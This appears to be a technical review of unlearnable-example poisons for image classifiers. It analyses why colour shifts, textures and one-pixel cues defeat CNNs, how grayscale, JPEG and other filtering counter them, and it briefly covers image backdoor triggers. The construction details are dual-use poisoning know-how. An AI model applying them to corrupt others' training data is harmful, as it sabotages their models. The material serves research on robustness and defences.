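Other results fit this loosely. Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *DiffUE*, also used a strong version of the noise. Accuracy was 11.98% without filtering, and grayscale conversion raised it to 83.23%. The noise in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments was weaker, with 18.26% accuracy without filtering, and it allowed a fuller recovery.

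### The ImageNet exception

Grayscale conversion failed clearly in one of Liu and colleagues' own experiments. They used 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, and doubled the bound to 16. Error-minimising noise reduced accuracy from 59.66% to 4.88%, and grayscale conversion raised it only to 8.52%.

Because of an error in Huang and colleagues' published code, the experiment trained the classifier on class-wise noise instead of the intended sample-wise noise. Huang and colleagues acknowledged the error to Liu and colleagues. Class-wise noise is the same for every image in a class, so a network can learn its spatial details even if they are complex. On CIFAR-10 the difference between the two types is modest. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues quote Huang and colleagues' original results as 16.4% for class-wise noise and 19.9% for sample-wise noise.

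Liu and colleagues could not just correct the error and repeat the test. With sample-wise noise on 100 classes, the surrogate never reached the accuracy at which the optimisation stops. It did reach that accuracy with 10 classes, but the noise then had very little effect. They suspect this is because ImageNet's pictures are more complex and it has more classes, with fewer images in each.

The larger bound is a more likely reason that grayscale conversion failed than the number of classes alone. A larger bound leaves room for a stronger brightness shift or spatial pattern. On CIFAR-10, Liu, Zhao and Larson found that the conversion restored accuracy to 93.01% at the usual bound, but to only 60.85% in one experiment and 80.60% in another with a bound of 16. CIFAR-100 also has 100 classes, and the conversion still raised accuracy from 7.25% to 67.46%, close to the clean grayscale figure.

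Colour clearly carries much of the poison in some later ImageNet experiments, but not in all. Removing it raised accuracy from 31.52% to 49.78% in Liu, Zhao and Larson's tests, compared with 58.24% for clean grayscale images, and from 2.80% to 41.72% in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests. In Meng and colleagues' tests, removing colour lowered accuracy from 28.99% to 17.93%.

### Newer poisons under grayscale

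Researchers now routinely test new poisons against grayscale conversion, and many recent designs survive it. Meng and colleagues' Deep Hiding conceals a second picture, such as one of a desk, inside each photograph. Its class-wise form held accuracy to 10.08% without a filter and 10.32% in grayscale. DiffUE encodes a photograph as a compact description of its content, changes that description slightly, and generates the image again. Meerza and colleagues report that it held accuracy to 10.79% without a filter and 13.99% in grayscale. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports strong resistance to grayscale conversion and to random shuffling of the colour channels.

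Recent poisons do not always remain effective once colour is removed, though. One of the poisons Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested, a 2024 method, treats the conflict between defender and exploiter as a game. It reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.71%, but grayscale conversion restored accuracy to 89.52%, slightly higher than for the original error-minimising noise.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' own poison, DUNE, allows the most direct test of colour because it has two separable parts. One adds a fixed amount to each colour channel for every image in a class, so it is a pure colour shift by construction. The other is spatial noise. With the simplest version of each part, ResNet-18 scored as follows:

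| Part of the poison | No filter | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift only | 32.41% | 70.93% | 47.25% |
| Spatial noise only | 28.59% | 18.68% | 80.66% |
| Both | 26.28% | 17.99% | 42.54% |

Grayscale conversion undid much of the colour shift's effect and none of the spatial noise's, as the colour explanation predicts. Accuracy recovered only to 70.93%, still well short of normal, probably because the colour shift is so large. DUNE penalises its colour part only when measures of image similarity fall too low, instead of keeping it within the usual bound of 8. One of these measures allows typical changes of about 25. A shift that large can leave a substantial change in brightness after conversion and can exceed the rounding steps of strong JPEG compression, which would explain why JPEG recovered so little.

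## How convolutional and fully connected layers treat a colour shift

Liu and colleagues suggested that channel dependence and translation invariance might explain why CNNs exploit colour shifts so readily, but they did not test the idea.

Convolutional and fully connected units both add up contributions from the red, green and blue channels. If the conjecture is right, the networks' difference in vulnerability must therefore come mainly from how they treat position.

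### A colour shift inside a layer

Suppose a poisoner adds $t_R$ to every red value of an image, $t_G$ to every green value and $t_B$ to every blue value. Each filter weight multiplies the value beneath it, so a filter's output changes by

$$\Delta H_{i,j} = t_R S_R + t_G S_G + t_B S_B$$

where $S_R$ is the sum of the filter's nine red weights, and $S_G$ and $S_B$ are the sums for green and blue. The right-hand side does not contain $i$ or $j$, so the change is the same at every position. For example, if the sums are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, raising red by 8 and lowering blue by 8 adds 8 to the output everywhere.

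The formula holds wherever the whole window lies inside the image. For a 3 by 3 filter on a 32 by 32 image, this is true at 900 of the 1,024 positions. At the border, part of the window covers padding, which has no tint if it is all zeros.

Average pooling preserves the change, because the mean of a constant is the same constant. Most CNNs also apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, before they pool. An output that is negative both with and without the tint then stays at zero, while one that is positive in both cases changes by the full 8. The pooled change therefore lies between 0 and 8. Changes at different positions never cancel, because they all have the same sign.

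The filter in this example subtracts blue from red, so its output stays the same if the whole image gets brighter and both channels rise by the same amount. Because a photograph's channels usually vary together, the subtraction removes much of the photograph and keeps the tint.

A fully connected unit has 1,024 separate weights for each channel. To follow the same rule, it needs roughly equal weights within each channel, which the architecture doesn't enforce. A fully connected network can still learn a tint. The gradient for each weight is an error term multiplied by that weight's input, and a tint adds the same amount to all 1,024 red inputs, so it pushes all the red weights equally in the same direction. But a checkerboard would push alternate weights up and down just as strongly, so the architecture doesn't favour the tint.

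### What a shift-invariant linear classifier can use

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, worked out exactly what invariance costs a linear classifier with two classes. They use circular shifts, in which values that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. They call a classifier shift-invariant if it puts every shifted copy of a signal in the same class. For a signal $x$ with $d$ values and average $\bar{x}$, they define the DC component as

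$$f_{dc}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i = \sqrt{d}\,\bar{x}$$

The DC component is the signal's average multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$, so for a constant signal its magnitude equals the signal's Euclidean norm.

A linear classifier computes the score $w \cdot x$ and compares it with a threshold $T$. If $w$ has length 1, the margin is the gap between the lowest score in one class and the highest in the other. Singla and colleagues show in their first theorem that a linear classifier can separate two classes, including all their shifted copies, only if every signal in one class has a lower DC component than every signal in the other. The largest margin is then the gap between the two groups of DC components, and the classifier that achieves it weights every position equally.

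The proof averages over shifts. Across all $d$ shifts of $x$, each position receives every value of $x$ exactly once, so the average of the shifted copies is a constant signal equal to $\bar{x}$. With $x^{(s)}$ for $x$ shifted by $s$ places, the average score is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{s=0}^{d-1} w\cdot x^{(s)} = \bar{x}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i = f_{dc}(w)\,f_{dc}(x)$$

If every shift of a signal $x_1$ scores below $T$, so does the average. If every shift of $x_2$ scores above $T$, its average does too. Hence

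$$f_{dc}(w)\,f_{dc}(x_1) < T < f_{dc}(w)\,f_{dc}(x_2)$$

This is impossible if $f_{dc}(w)$ is zero, and otherwise the DC components of $x_1$ and $x_2$ must differ. For the margin, the lowest score among the shifts of $x_2$ is at most the average score of those shifts, and the highest score among the shifts of $x_1$ is at least their average. The first score therefore exceeds the second by at most $f_{dc}(w)\,[f_{dc}(x_2) - f_{dc}(x_1)]$. A vector of length 1 has a DC component of at most 1, which it reaches when all its values are equal.

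Singla and colleagues show how shift invariance can reduce a classifier's margin, using two images, a white dot and a black dot, each on grey. If grey is 0 and the dots are 1 and −1, an ordinary linear classifier can separate the images with a margin of 2. A shift-invariant one has a margin of $2/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.0625 for a 32 by 32 image. They argue from this that invariance makes trained networks easier to fool at test time, but the same theorem also limits which poisons a classifier can learn from.

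### From one channel to three

The theorem covers a single channel. The extension to colour below is a derivation and does not come from their paper.

When a colour image moves, its three channels move together. Averaging over all shifts turns each channel into a constant, so the average score becomes

$$v_R\,f_{dc}(x_R) + v_G\,f_{dc}(x_G) + v_B\,f_{dc}(x_B), \qquad v_c = f_{dc}(w_c)$$

A shift-invariant linear classifier reduces the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to three numbers, the averages of the red, green and blue channels. It can therefore separate two classes only if a plane separates their images' average colours in the three-dimensional space of red, green and blue.

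Three numbers are enough for ten classes if each class has its own tint. Let $\mu_k$ be the tint of class $k$ and $u$ the average colour of a piece of noise. The score

$$s_k = \mu_k\cdot u - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_k\|^2$$

is highest for the tint closest to $u$, and it is linear in $u$. Such a classifier can therefore identify any ten distinct tints perfectly, but a pattern whose average is zero in every channel gives it nothing to work with.

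### A tint and a checkerboard of the same size

On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual bound of 8/255 is about 0.0314. Adding this amount to every value in one 32 by 32 channel gives a perturbation of length $\sqrt{1024}\times 8/255 \approx 1.004$. A checkerboard that raises half the pixels by 8 and lowers the others by 8 has the same length. Now suppose that a poisoner marks two classes with the same pattern but opposite signs. For the noise alone, without any photographs, the largest possible margins are as follows:

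| Pattern in one channel | Ordinary linear classifier | Shift-invariant linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform offset | 2.008 | 2.008 |
| Left half raised, right half lowered | 2.008 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | 2.008 | 0 |
| Random signs | 2.008 | About 0.05 |

An ordinary classifier, such as a fully connected layer, gets the same margin for every pattern. For a shift-invariant classifier, only the uniform offset gives the full margin. Moving the checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its opposite, so the two classes contain the same shifted copies. Random signs rarely cancel completely, so a small difference in the average usually remains.

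The pattern of two halves must be shifted by 16 pixels to turn into its opposite. Random cropping usually moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 4 pixels, so a network that has learned to tolerate only such small shifts could still use the two halves. It could also use the poison made of four coloured patches, which a fully shift-invariant linear classifier would reduce to its average colour.

### One hidden layer

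Because real networks are nonlinear, Singla and colleagues also analysed networks with one hidden layer, using the fact that infinitely wide networks trained on squared error behave like kernel regression. A kernel $k(z,x)$ measures how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts the label of $z$ from its similarity to each training example. A fully connected network and a CNN with average pooling have different kernels. The CNN's kernel compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other and averages the results, so it ignores the patches' positions.

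The training set in their second theorem has only two signals, $x$ with the label 1 and $-x$ with the label −1, and the networks have no added constants. The fully connected network learns

$$g(z) = \frac{z\cdot x}{x\cdot x}$$

so it classifies a new signal by how well it matches $x$ position by position. The CNN's output is proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

so its decision depends only on whether the values of $z$ add up to more or less than zero. In this case a nonlinear network learns the same rule as the best shift-invariant linear classifier.

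A short derivation shows why the ReLU makes no difference here, even for a network of ordinary width. For any number $t$, $\max(t,0) - \max(-t,0) = t$. When the network processes $x$ and then $-x$, the difference between the two results is therefore linear, and averaging over positions leaves

$$f(x) - f(-x) = \bar{x}\sum_j v_j S_j$$

where $S_j$ is the sum of the weights in filter $j$ and $v_j$ is the weight that the last layer gives that filter. If a pattern's average is zero, the network gives the pattern and its opposite identical outputs, whatever it has learned. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the kernel's similarity table for the two training signals to be invertible.

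The network can still detect patterns with a zero average. Take a 2 by 2 filter with the weights ¼ and −¼ in the top row and −¼ and ¼ in the bottom row. On a flat area its output is 0. On a checkerboard of 8 and −8 its outputs alternate between 8 and −8, the ReLU turns them into 8 and 0, and their average is 4. The opposite checkerboard also gives 4, so the network can detect that a checkerboard is present but cannot use its sign. A poisoner could therefore give each class a different texture, and an invariant CNN could learn to distinguish them.

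### What gradient descent favours

A network that can use several cues may still learn some of them more readily than others. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) examines this for networks without nonlinear functions. All such networks compute a single weighted sum of the input, with some overall weight vector $\beta$, but the architecture affects which $\beta$ gradient descent finds. In a fully connected linear network, depth has no influence on this choice, and the result is the same as training a single weight vector directly. In a linear convolutional network with $L$ layers, training favours a small value of

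$$\sum_k |\hat{\beta}_k|^{2/L}$$

where $\hat{\beta}$ is the Fourier transform of $\beta$, which expresses it as a sum of waves. Keeping this sum small favours a $\beta$ made of few frequencies, and more strongly so in deeper networks.

If a weight vector of length 1 over a row of 1,024 inputs has equal weights, it contains a single frequency, and with two layers the sum is 1. If it puts all its weight on one pixel, it contains 1,024 frequencies of size 1/32 each, and the sum is 32. With three layers, the single-pixel sum rises to about 102, while the equal-weight sum stays at 1. A convolutional network with two or three layers would therefore be biased towards the uniform cue, but a fully connected one would not, because the two weight vectors have the same ordinary length.

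However, weights that alternate between positive and negative also consist of a single frequency, the highest, and are penalised no more than equal weights. A preference for few frequencies therefore favours simple repeating patterns over irregular ones, but does not favour colour in particular. The networks in this theory also have filters as wide as the input and end in a fully connected layer. They lack the average pooling that removes the alternating pattern in the shift-invariant case.

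Fully connected networks have a symmetry that helps predict which patterns they learn more easily. Their first layer computes $Wx$. Let $U$ be any rotation or reflection of the 3,072-dimensional space of images. Replacing every image $x$ with $Ux$ and the starting weights $W$ with $WU^\top$ leaves the layer's output unchanged, because $WU^\top Ux = Wx$. The outputs of the original and transformed networks also match throughout training, because each gradient step for the new weights is the original step multiplied by $U^\top$. If the starting weights are independent draws from the same zero-mean normal distribution, $WU^\top$ is as likely a starting point as $W$, so a fully connected network learns equally well, on average, from the original images and from the rotated or reflected ones.

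One such reflection reverses the sign of every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern, which turns a checkerboard into a uniform offset. A fully connected network would thus learn the two equally easily from the noise alone, so any preference has to come from the photographs underneath. Photographs differ greatly in overall brightness and colour, which makes a tint hard to detect. But their neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so they contain little that resembles a fine checkerboard, and an added one stands out.

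By this argument, a fully connected network should find a fixed, fine pattern easier to use than a tint of the same size. This fits the spatial patterns in the noise that Liu and colleagues made with an MLP. The argument may also help explain why noise made on CNNs failed to harm their MLP, although it gives no estimate of the effect's size. It assumes plain gradient descent and images that stay in place, so random cropping would weaken it.

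### A trigger in one colour channel

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, report a small test of how poison in one colour channel affects the others. Their paper is about backdoors. In an appendix, they describe poisoning a single channel and then placing the trigger in different channels at test time:

| Channels with the trigger at test time | Success |
|---|---|
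| 0 (apparently the poisoned channel) | 98.20% |
| 1 | 88.63% |
| 2 | 64.70% |
| 0 and 1 | 94.90% |
| 0 and 2 | 97.50% |
| 1 and 2 | 94.32% |
| All three | 59.66% |

The appendix labels the measure "% Destroyed", which presumably means the share of images that the trigger moves to the poisoner's chosen class. The appendix doesn't identify the dataset or network for this test.

The trigger clearly works in channels that the poisoner did not alter. Granziol and Flynn describe this as leakage between channels and say that it needs further testing. A natural explanation is that a filter combines the channels, so it can respond to the trigger's shape in any channel for which it has suitable weights.

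Simple addition cannot explain the whole table, though. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Granziol and Flynn used a linear model and a four-pixel trigger. One pixel succeeded about 13% of the time, two pixels 48%, three 88% and all four 98%. Each pixel added to the same score, so more pixels always helped. With the colour channels, adding the trigger to channel 2 raises success from 88.63% to 94.32% if channel 1 already has it, but lowers it from 94.90% to 59.66% if channels 0 and 1 both have it. The effect of channel 2 therefore depends on which other channels carry the trigger. The network may be responding partly to colour contrast, which largely disappears when all three channels carry the same trigger.

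The test only weakly supports the conjecture about CNNs. It includes no fully connected network for comparison, and backdoor triggers are usually small local shapes, whereas a colour shift covers the whole image. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) continues the work with a trigger that marks all three channels, so it does not resolve the question of leakage.

### Photographs and imperfect invariance

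The margins calculated above are for noise alone, but a network receives the noise added to photographs, whose average colours vary widely. Suppose that average red follows the same normal distribution in two classes of photographs, with a standard deviation of 30. If the poison raises red by 8 in one class and lowers it by 8 in the other, the best threshold on average red still misclassifies about 39% of images.

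Comparing channels can greatly reduce the error. Suppose the poison also shifts blue by 8 in the opposite direction to red. The difference between red and blue then shifts by 16 in each class. If this difference has a standard deviation of only 10 among the original photographs, the error falls to about 5%.

Even that would not fully explain why the surrogate's error falls below 1% on error-minimising noise. The surrogate probably also uses local colour, the noise's remaining spatial pattern, or some of the photographs' content.

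The theory also assumes more invariance than real CNNs have. Singla and colleagues explain that even with circular padding and global average pooling, a CNN is guaranteed to be invariant only to shifts that are multiples of the product of its strides. A stride is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. The usual version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 halves its feature maps three times, each with a stride of 2, so the product is 8.

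By the averaging argument, a linear classifier that is invariant only to shifts of 8 pixels can use 64 averages per channel, one for each position in a repeating 8 by 8 tile. A checkerboard fits exactly into such a tile, so its margin returns from 0 to the full 2.008. A CNN with strides can therefore, in principle, distinguish a checkerboard from its opposite. Random cropping removes this cue, because half of the possible shifts reverse the checkerboard.

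Invariance can therefore come from the training data as well as from the architecture. The first theorem applies to any linear classifier that must give all shifted copies the same label, including a fully connected one trained on those copies. A comparison between a CNN and an MLP depends partly on how much random cropping is used in training.

Zero padding weakens invariance further, but trained networks still differ considerably in how they respond to shifts. On CIFAR-10, Singla and colleagues found that their ResNets gave the same label after a random shift more than 75% of the time, compared with 29.18% for an MLP trained to have sparse connections.

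### Poisons made of local texture

If CNNs were vulnerable only to shifts in average colour, a poison without a consistent tint would not harm them. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), designed one that does. They build the noise by sliding a 3 by 3 window across an image-sized grid. The first two rows and columns contain random numbers, and each further value is a fixed weighted sum of the other eight values in its window:

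$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8 x_{t-8}$$

Each class has its own set of coefficients $\beta$ for each colour channel. The random starting values differ between images, so images in the same class have different noise, but neighbouring values in that noise always follow the same rule.

A small filter can check the rule. If its weights are the eight coefficients and −1, its output is $\beta_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + \beta_8 x_{t-8} - x_t$, which is zero everywhere on noise from that class. On noise from another class, the output is generally not zero. A network can apply one such filter for each set of coefficients, average each filter's absolute output over the image, and choose the class with the smallest average. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer CNN by hand and found that it classified the noise perfectly.

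Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scale the eight coefficients to add up to 1, so with the −1 the filter's weights add up to zero. By the formula for a colour shift, a uniform offset then has no effect on the filter's output, so the filter cannot be using a uniform tint.

The noise also has no consistent average colour. Its starting values are as likely to be positive as negative, so any piece of noise and its opposite are equally likely in the same class. Reversing the sign of the noise reverses the ranking of a linear classifier's scores, so a classifier that labels one version correctly will mislabel the other, whether or not it is shift-invariant. Apart from a small gain from constants added to the scores, its accuracy on fresh noise cannot exceed 50%. This is consistent with the 39.58% that a linear classifier reached in the experiment on linear separability.

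Yet autoregressive noise is very effective against CNNs. Noise with a length of 1, almost the same as a uniform shift of 8 in one channel, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.62% to 11.75%. Error-minimising noise of the same length reduced it to 16.84%. The difference was far larger on CIFAR-100, where autoregressive noise reduced accuracy from 75.30% to 4.24% and error-minimising noise only to 74.58%. A length of 1 is well below the maximum of about 1.74 that the usual bound allows across three channels, so error-minimising noise may need to be larger to work on CIFAR-100. Even so, a CNN can learn a shortcut based on texture at least as readily as one based on colour.

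A poison can also create a texture cue without adding a separate pattern. The Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset (CUDA) blurs every image with a small filter specific to its class, which changes how each pixel relates to its neighbours. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, found that ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 23.25% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.34% after normal training. A filter whose weights add up to 1 hardly changes the average colour, but any other filter also makes the image lighter or darker, so CUDA may provide a brightness cue as well.

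CUDA makes much larger changes than the other poisons. The largest change to any value in an image averages 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for error-minimising noise, and the blur is visible. CUDA's success therefore doesn't show that a blur would work as well within the usual bound.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura confirmed that the network had learned to recognise the blur. Accuracy was 93.17% when they blurred each test image with the filter for its own class, and 6.38% when they used the filter for a different class. They then tried to remove the cue from the training images. Sharpening each image by a random amount raised clean test accuracy only to 29.01%, and removing high frequencies raised it to 37.48%. Doing both raised it to 78.53%. This is probably because random sharpening varies the relation between neighbouring pixels within a class, while the frequency filter removes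 the fine detail where blurs differ most.

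## Colour and position as shortcuts in controlled experiments

Experiments that plant visible cues in training images do not support the idea that convolution makes colour an especially easy shortcut. If it did, fully connected networks should rely on colour less than CNNs do, even when the colour is easy to see. In the most direct comparison, the fully connected network relied on colour more exclusively than the CNN did.

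### Four equally good cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used dSprites, a collection of 64 by 64 images that each show one simple shape on black. They coloured the shapes and built a training set in which colour, shape, size and orientation each perfectly predicted the label, while position varied at random. For example, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 only medium green ellipses and class 3 only large blue triangles, each at its own range of angles. They call this a diagonal training set because the images would fill only the diagonal of a table with colours as rows and shapes as columns.

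A network can label every training image correctly from any one of the four cues. To find out which one it had used, Scimeca and colleagues tested it on off-diagonal images, which combine the cues in new ways. A small green triangle belongs to class 1 by size, class 2 by colour and class 3 by shape, so the answer reveals the cue. Four cues with three values each give 81 combinations, and the training set contains only three of them. For each cue $k$, the accuracy over all combinations, treating that cue as the correct answer, is

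$$\text{acc}_k = \frac{1}{3^4}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_4} P\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_4}) = i_k\big]$$

where $X_{i_1,\dots,i_4}$ is an image with those values of the four cues. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because any two cues agree in a third of the combinations.

One experiment compared a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer CNN called ResNet20, and a vision transformer. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% for the other cues, which is chance level, so they had learned nothing else. ResNet20 also responded somewhat to size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. Ten runs from different starting weights gave much the same ranking.

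Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour by its simplicity. They looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could label the images by a given cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation. Earlier theory holds that a network with random weights computes a function $f$ with a probability of at most about $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Simple functions therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to reach one. Scimeca and colleagues checked this by taking networks that relied on shape, size or orientation, shifting their weights at random and retraining them on the diagonal set. The further they shifted the weights, the more the retrained networks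 relied on colour.

The weight counts come only from convolutional networks, so they don't directly explain the fully connected result. But colour is also a simple feature for a fully connected network in this experiment. The shapes are red, green or blue on black, so each image has only one nonzero channel, which identifies the class. A unit can detect that channel by giving equal weight to every pixel in it.

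### Coloured digits

The well-known Coloured MNIST test codes colour by input channel even more directly, with red digits appearing only in the first channel and green digits only in the second. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built it from MNIST, a set of grayscale handwritten digits, to test a training method meant to ignore unreliable cues. Their network was fully connected. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), it had one hidden layer and took as input the 392 values in the red and green channels of a 14 by 14 image.

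The task has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. In the test set the relation reverses, and colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

With ordinary training, the fully connected network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. The same kind of network trained on grayscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. A rule based on colour alone would average 85% in training and score 10% in the test, so the first network had learned mostly colour. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), a later benchmark of training methods, reported 10.0% accuracy for ordinary training on the reversed colours.

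This shows that a fully connected network can read colour from the input channels, but not that it prefers colour, because the experiment made colour the better predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* includes a fairer variant in which the digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and colour only 75% or 80%. A learner that weighed the two cues ideally would have a loss of 0.28 once the colours were reversed. The fully connected network with the lowest training loss had a test loss of about 0.5, no better than always predicting zero. It may have relied too heavily on colour, although memorising the wrong labels would also raise the loss.

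### A fixed place in the image

Position should separate the architectures more clearly. A fully connected unit can put a large weight on one pixel and so respond to a bright spot there and nowhere else. If a pixel is always white in one class, every image of that class pushes the same weight in the same direction, so the network can learn the cue quickly.

An exactly shift-invariant network cannot use the position of a spot as a cue. On a plain background, an image with a white spot in the left corner is a shifted copy of one with the spot in the right corner, so both must get the same output. On a photograph, the network could tell the two positions apart only by what the spot covers.

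In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. They add in a footnote that a CNN's design would prevent it from taking this shortcut.

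Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared the architectures on a similar cue. They added a 4 by 4 pixel white patch to every training image, in a position that depended on the class, in four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The patch covers at most about 2% of an image. They then measured how much a network's accuracy differed between test images with and without the patch.

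All the networks were nearly perfect with the patch and much worse without it. The difference was smallest for CNNs, larger for MLPs and largest for vision transformers. Suhail and Sethi also generated images meant to reconstruct what each network had learned. The CNNs' images kept some features of the real objects, while the transformers' images consisted almost entirely of patches.

The ranking fits the argument about position, because a vision transformer's position codes make location available from the start. Without these codes, self-attention treats the pieces of the image as an unordered set, so the network can detect a white patch but not which piece contains it. The later conference version by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) tested transformers without position codes but describes them inconsistently. According to the abstract, these transformers in particular almost entirely ignore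 the real image, whereas the body places them much closer to CNNs than ordinary transformers are. The second description makes more sense given how self-attention works.

### Learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Suhail and colleagues found that a higher rate made networks depend more on the patch. They argue that a network trained quickly settles on whatever is easiest to learn, while slower training gives it time to learn other features.

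By contrast, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that higher learning rates made fully connected networks, CNNs, ResNets and a transformer rely less on misleading cues.

The training data probably explain the disagreement. Suhail and colleagues' patch predicts the class in every training image, but Barsbey and colleagues' datasets include some images in which the cue points to the wrong class. Their proposed mechanism depends on these exceptions. A high learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, so the network's predictions from the cue become very confident. Confident errors on the exceptions then dominate the loss.

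This effect can be strong. Suppose that a network in a two-class task scores the class indicated by the cue $k$ higher than the other class. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-k})$ on an image where the cue is right and $\log(1+e^{k})$ on an exception. If 2.5% of images are exceptions, as in Barsbey and colleagues' version of Coloured MNIST, they contribute about 10% of the total loss at $k=1$ and 95% at $k=5$. Each training step then mainly reduces the network's reliance on the cue.

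When a shortcut correctly predicts the label of every training image, greater confidence in it only brings the loss closer to zero. This is true of Suhail and colleagues' data and of the usual experiments with unlearnable examples, which perturb every training image. An exploiter whose training images are all poisoned should therefore not expect a higher learning rate to help. Suhail and Sethi also found that longer training strengthened the shortcut, so a high learning rate may have increased reliance on the patch partly because training progressed further in the same time.

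### One-pixel shortcuts

A positional cue can be much smaller than a patch and still ruin a CNN. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed a single pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. To choose them, they tried all 1,024 positions with eight colours, in which each channel is either 0 or at its maximum. For a position $p$ and colour $\xi$, the change to an image $x$ is

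$$d(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{3} |x_{c,p} - \xi_c|$$

They picked the position and colour with the highest ratio of the mean of $d$ to its variance over the class, so that the new pixel stands out strongly and by a similar amount in every image. The search needed no surrogate network and took about 30 seconds.

The clean test accuracies, with error-minimising noise made on ResNet-18 for comparison, were as follows:

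| Network | Clean training data | Error-minimising noise | One-pixel shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (small, early CNN) | 70.27% | 26.98% | 22.19% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.01% | 19.58% | 15.56% |
| DenseNet-121 (CNN) | 94.10% | 23.72% | 11.45% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (CNN) | 96.08% | 23.96% | 12.76% |
| CVT-7-4 (compact transformer) | 87.46% | 27.60% | 18.21% |
| CCT-7-3×1 (compact transformer) | 88.98% | 27.06% | 17.95% |

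The single pixel did more damage than the noise in every network. Wu and colleagues did not test a fully connected network, though its separate weights for each pixel should make the cue easy to learn.

To confirm that the networks had learned the pixel, the researchers moved each image's altered pixel, along with its label, onto another image. ResNet-18 then predicted the pixel's label 72.43% of the time. In the same test with error-minimising noise, it predicted the noise's label 48.97% of the time.

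Wu and colleagues also tested position and colour separately. ResNet-18's accuracy was 46.22% when each class had a fixed position but random colours, and 85.34%, not far below normal, when each class had a fixed colour but varying positions. A CNN can therefore learn a shortcut from position alone, and position was a much stronger shortcut than colour in this test. Colour's weak effect is unsurprising, because one pixel can change a channel's average by at most 255/1,024, or about 0.25, compared with 8 for a full tint.

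A one-pixel cue covers little area, but it can be a large perturbation. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a perturbation of Euclidean length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ when values run from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives almost exactly the same length, but spreads the change across the whole image.

Adversarial training with changes of up to 8 per value can cancel error-minimising noise, and it restored accuracy to 83.02%, but accuracy with the one-pixel shortcut was only 11.08%. When Wu and colleagues instead limited the total length of the changes to 2, which is enough to cancel the pixel, accuracy with the shortcut rose to 73.70%, about the same as for clean data under that training. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, raised accuracy to 61.68% with the one-pixel shortcut because it sometimes hides the pixel, but only to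 25.83% with noise that covers the whole image.

### How a CNN reads position

The one-pixel results contradict Geirhos and colleagues' footnote, at least for real CNNs. Wu and colleagues even trained ResNet-18 with random cropping and flipping, which move the pixel, so the network must have recovered the pixel's approximate position in some other way.

Zero padding is one source of position information, because the zeros mark the edge of the image. Even on a plain black background, the padding stands out after the first layer, because each filter adds a constant and that layer's output is usually not zero. Each further layer carries information about the edge further inwards. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) tested this with a small network designed to predict a map of positions. When applied directly to images, the network predicted position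 poorly without padding, better with one ring of zeros, and better still with two. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), also identifies zero padding as a key source.

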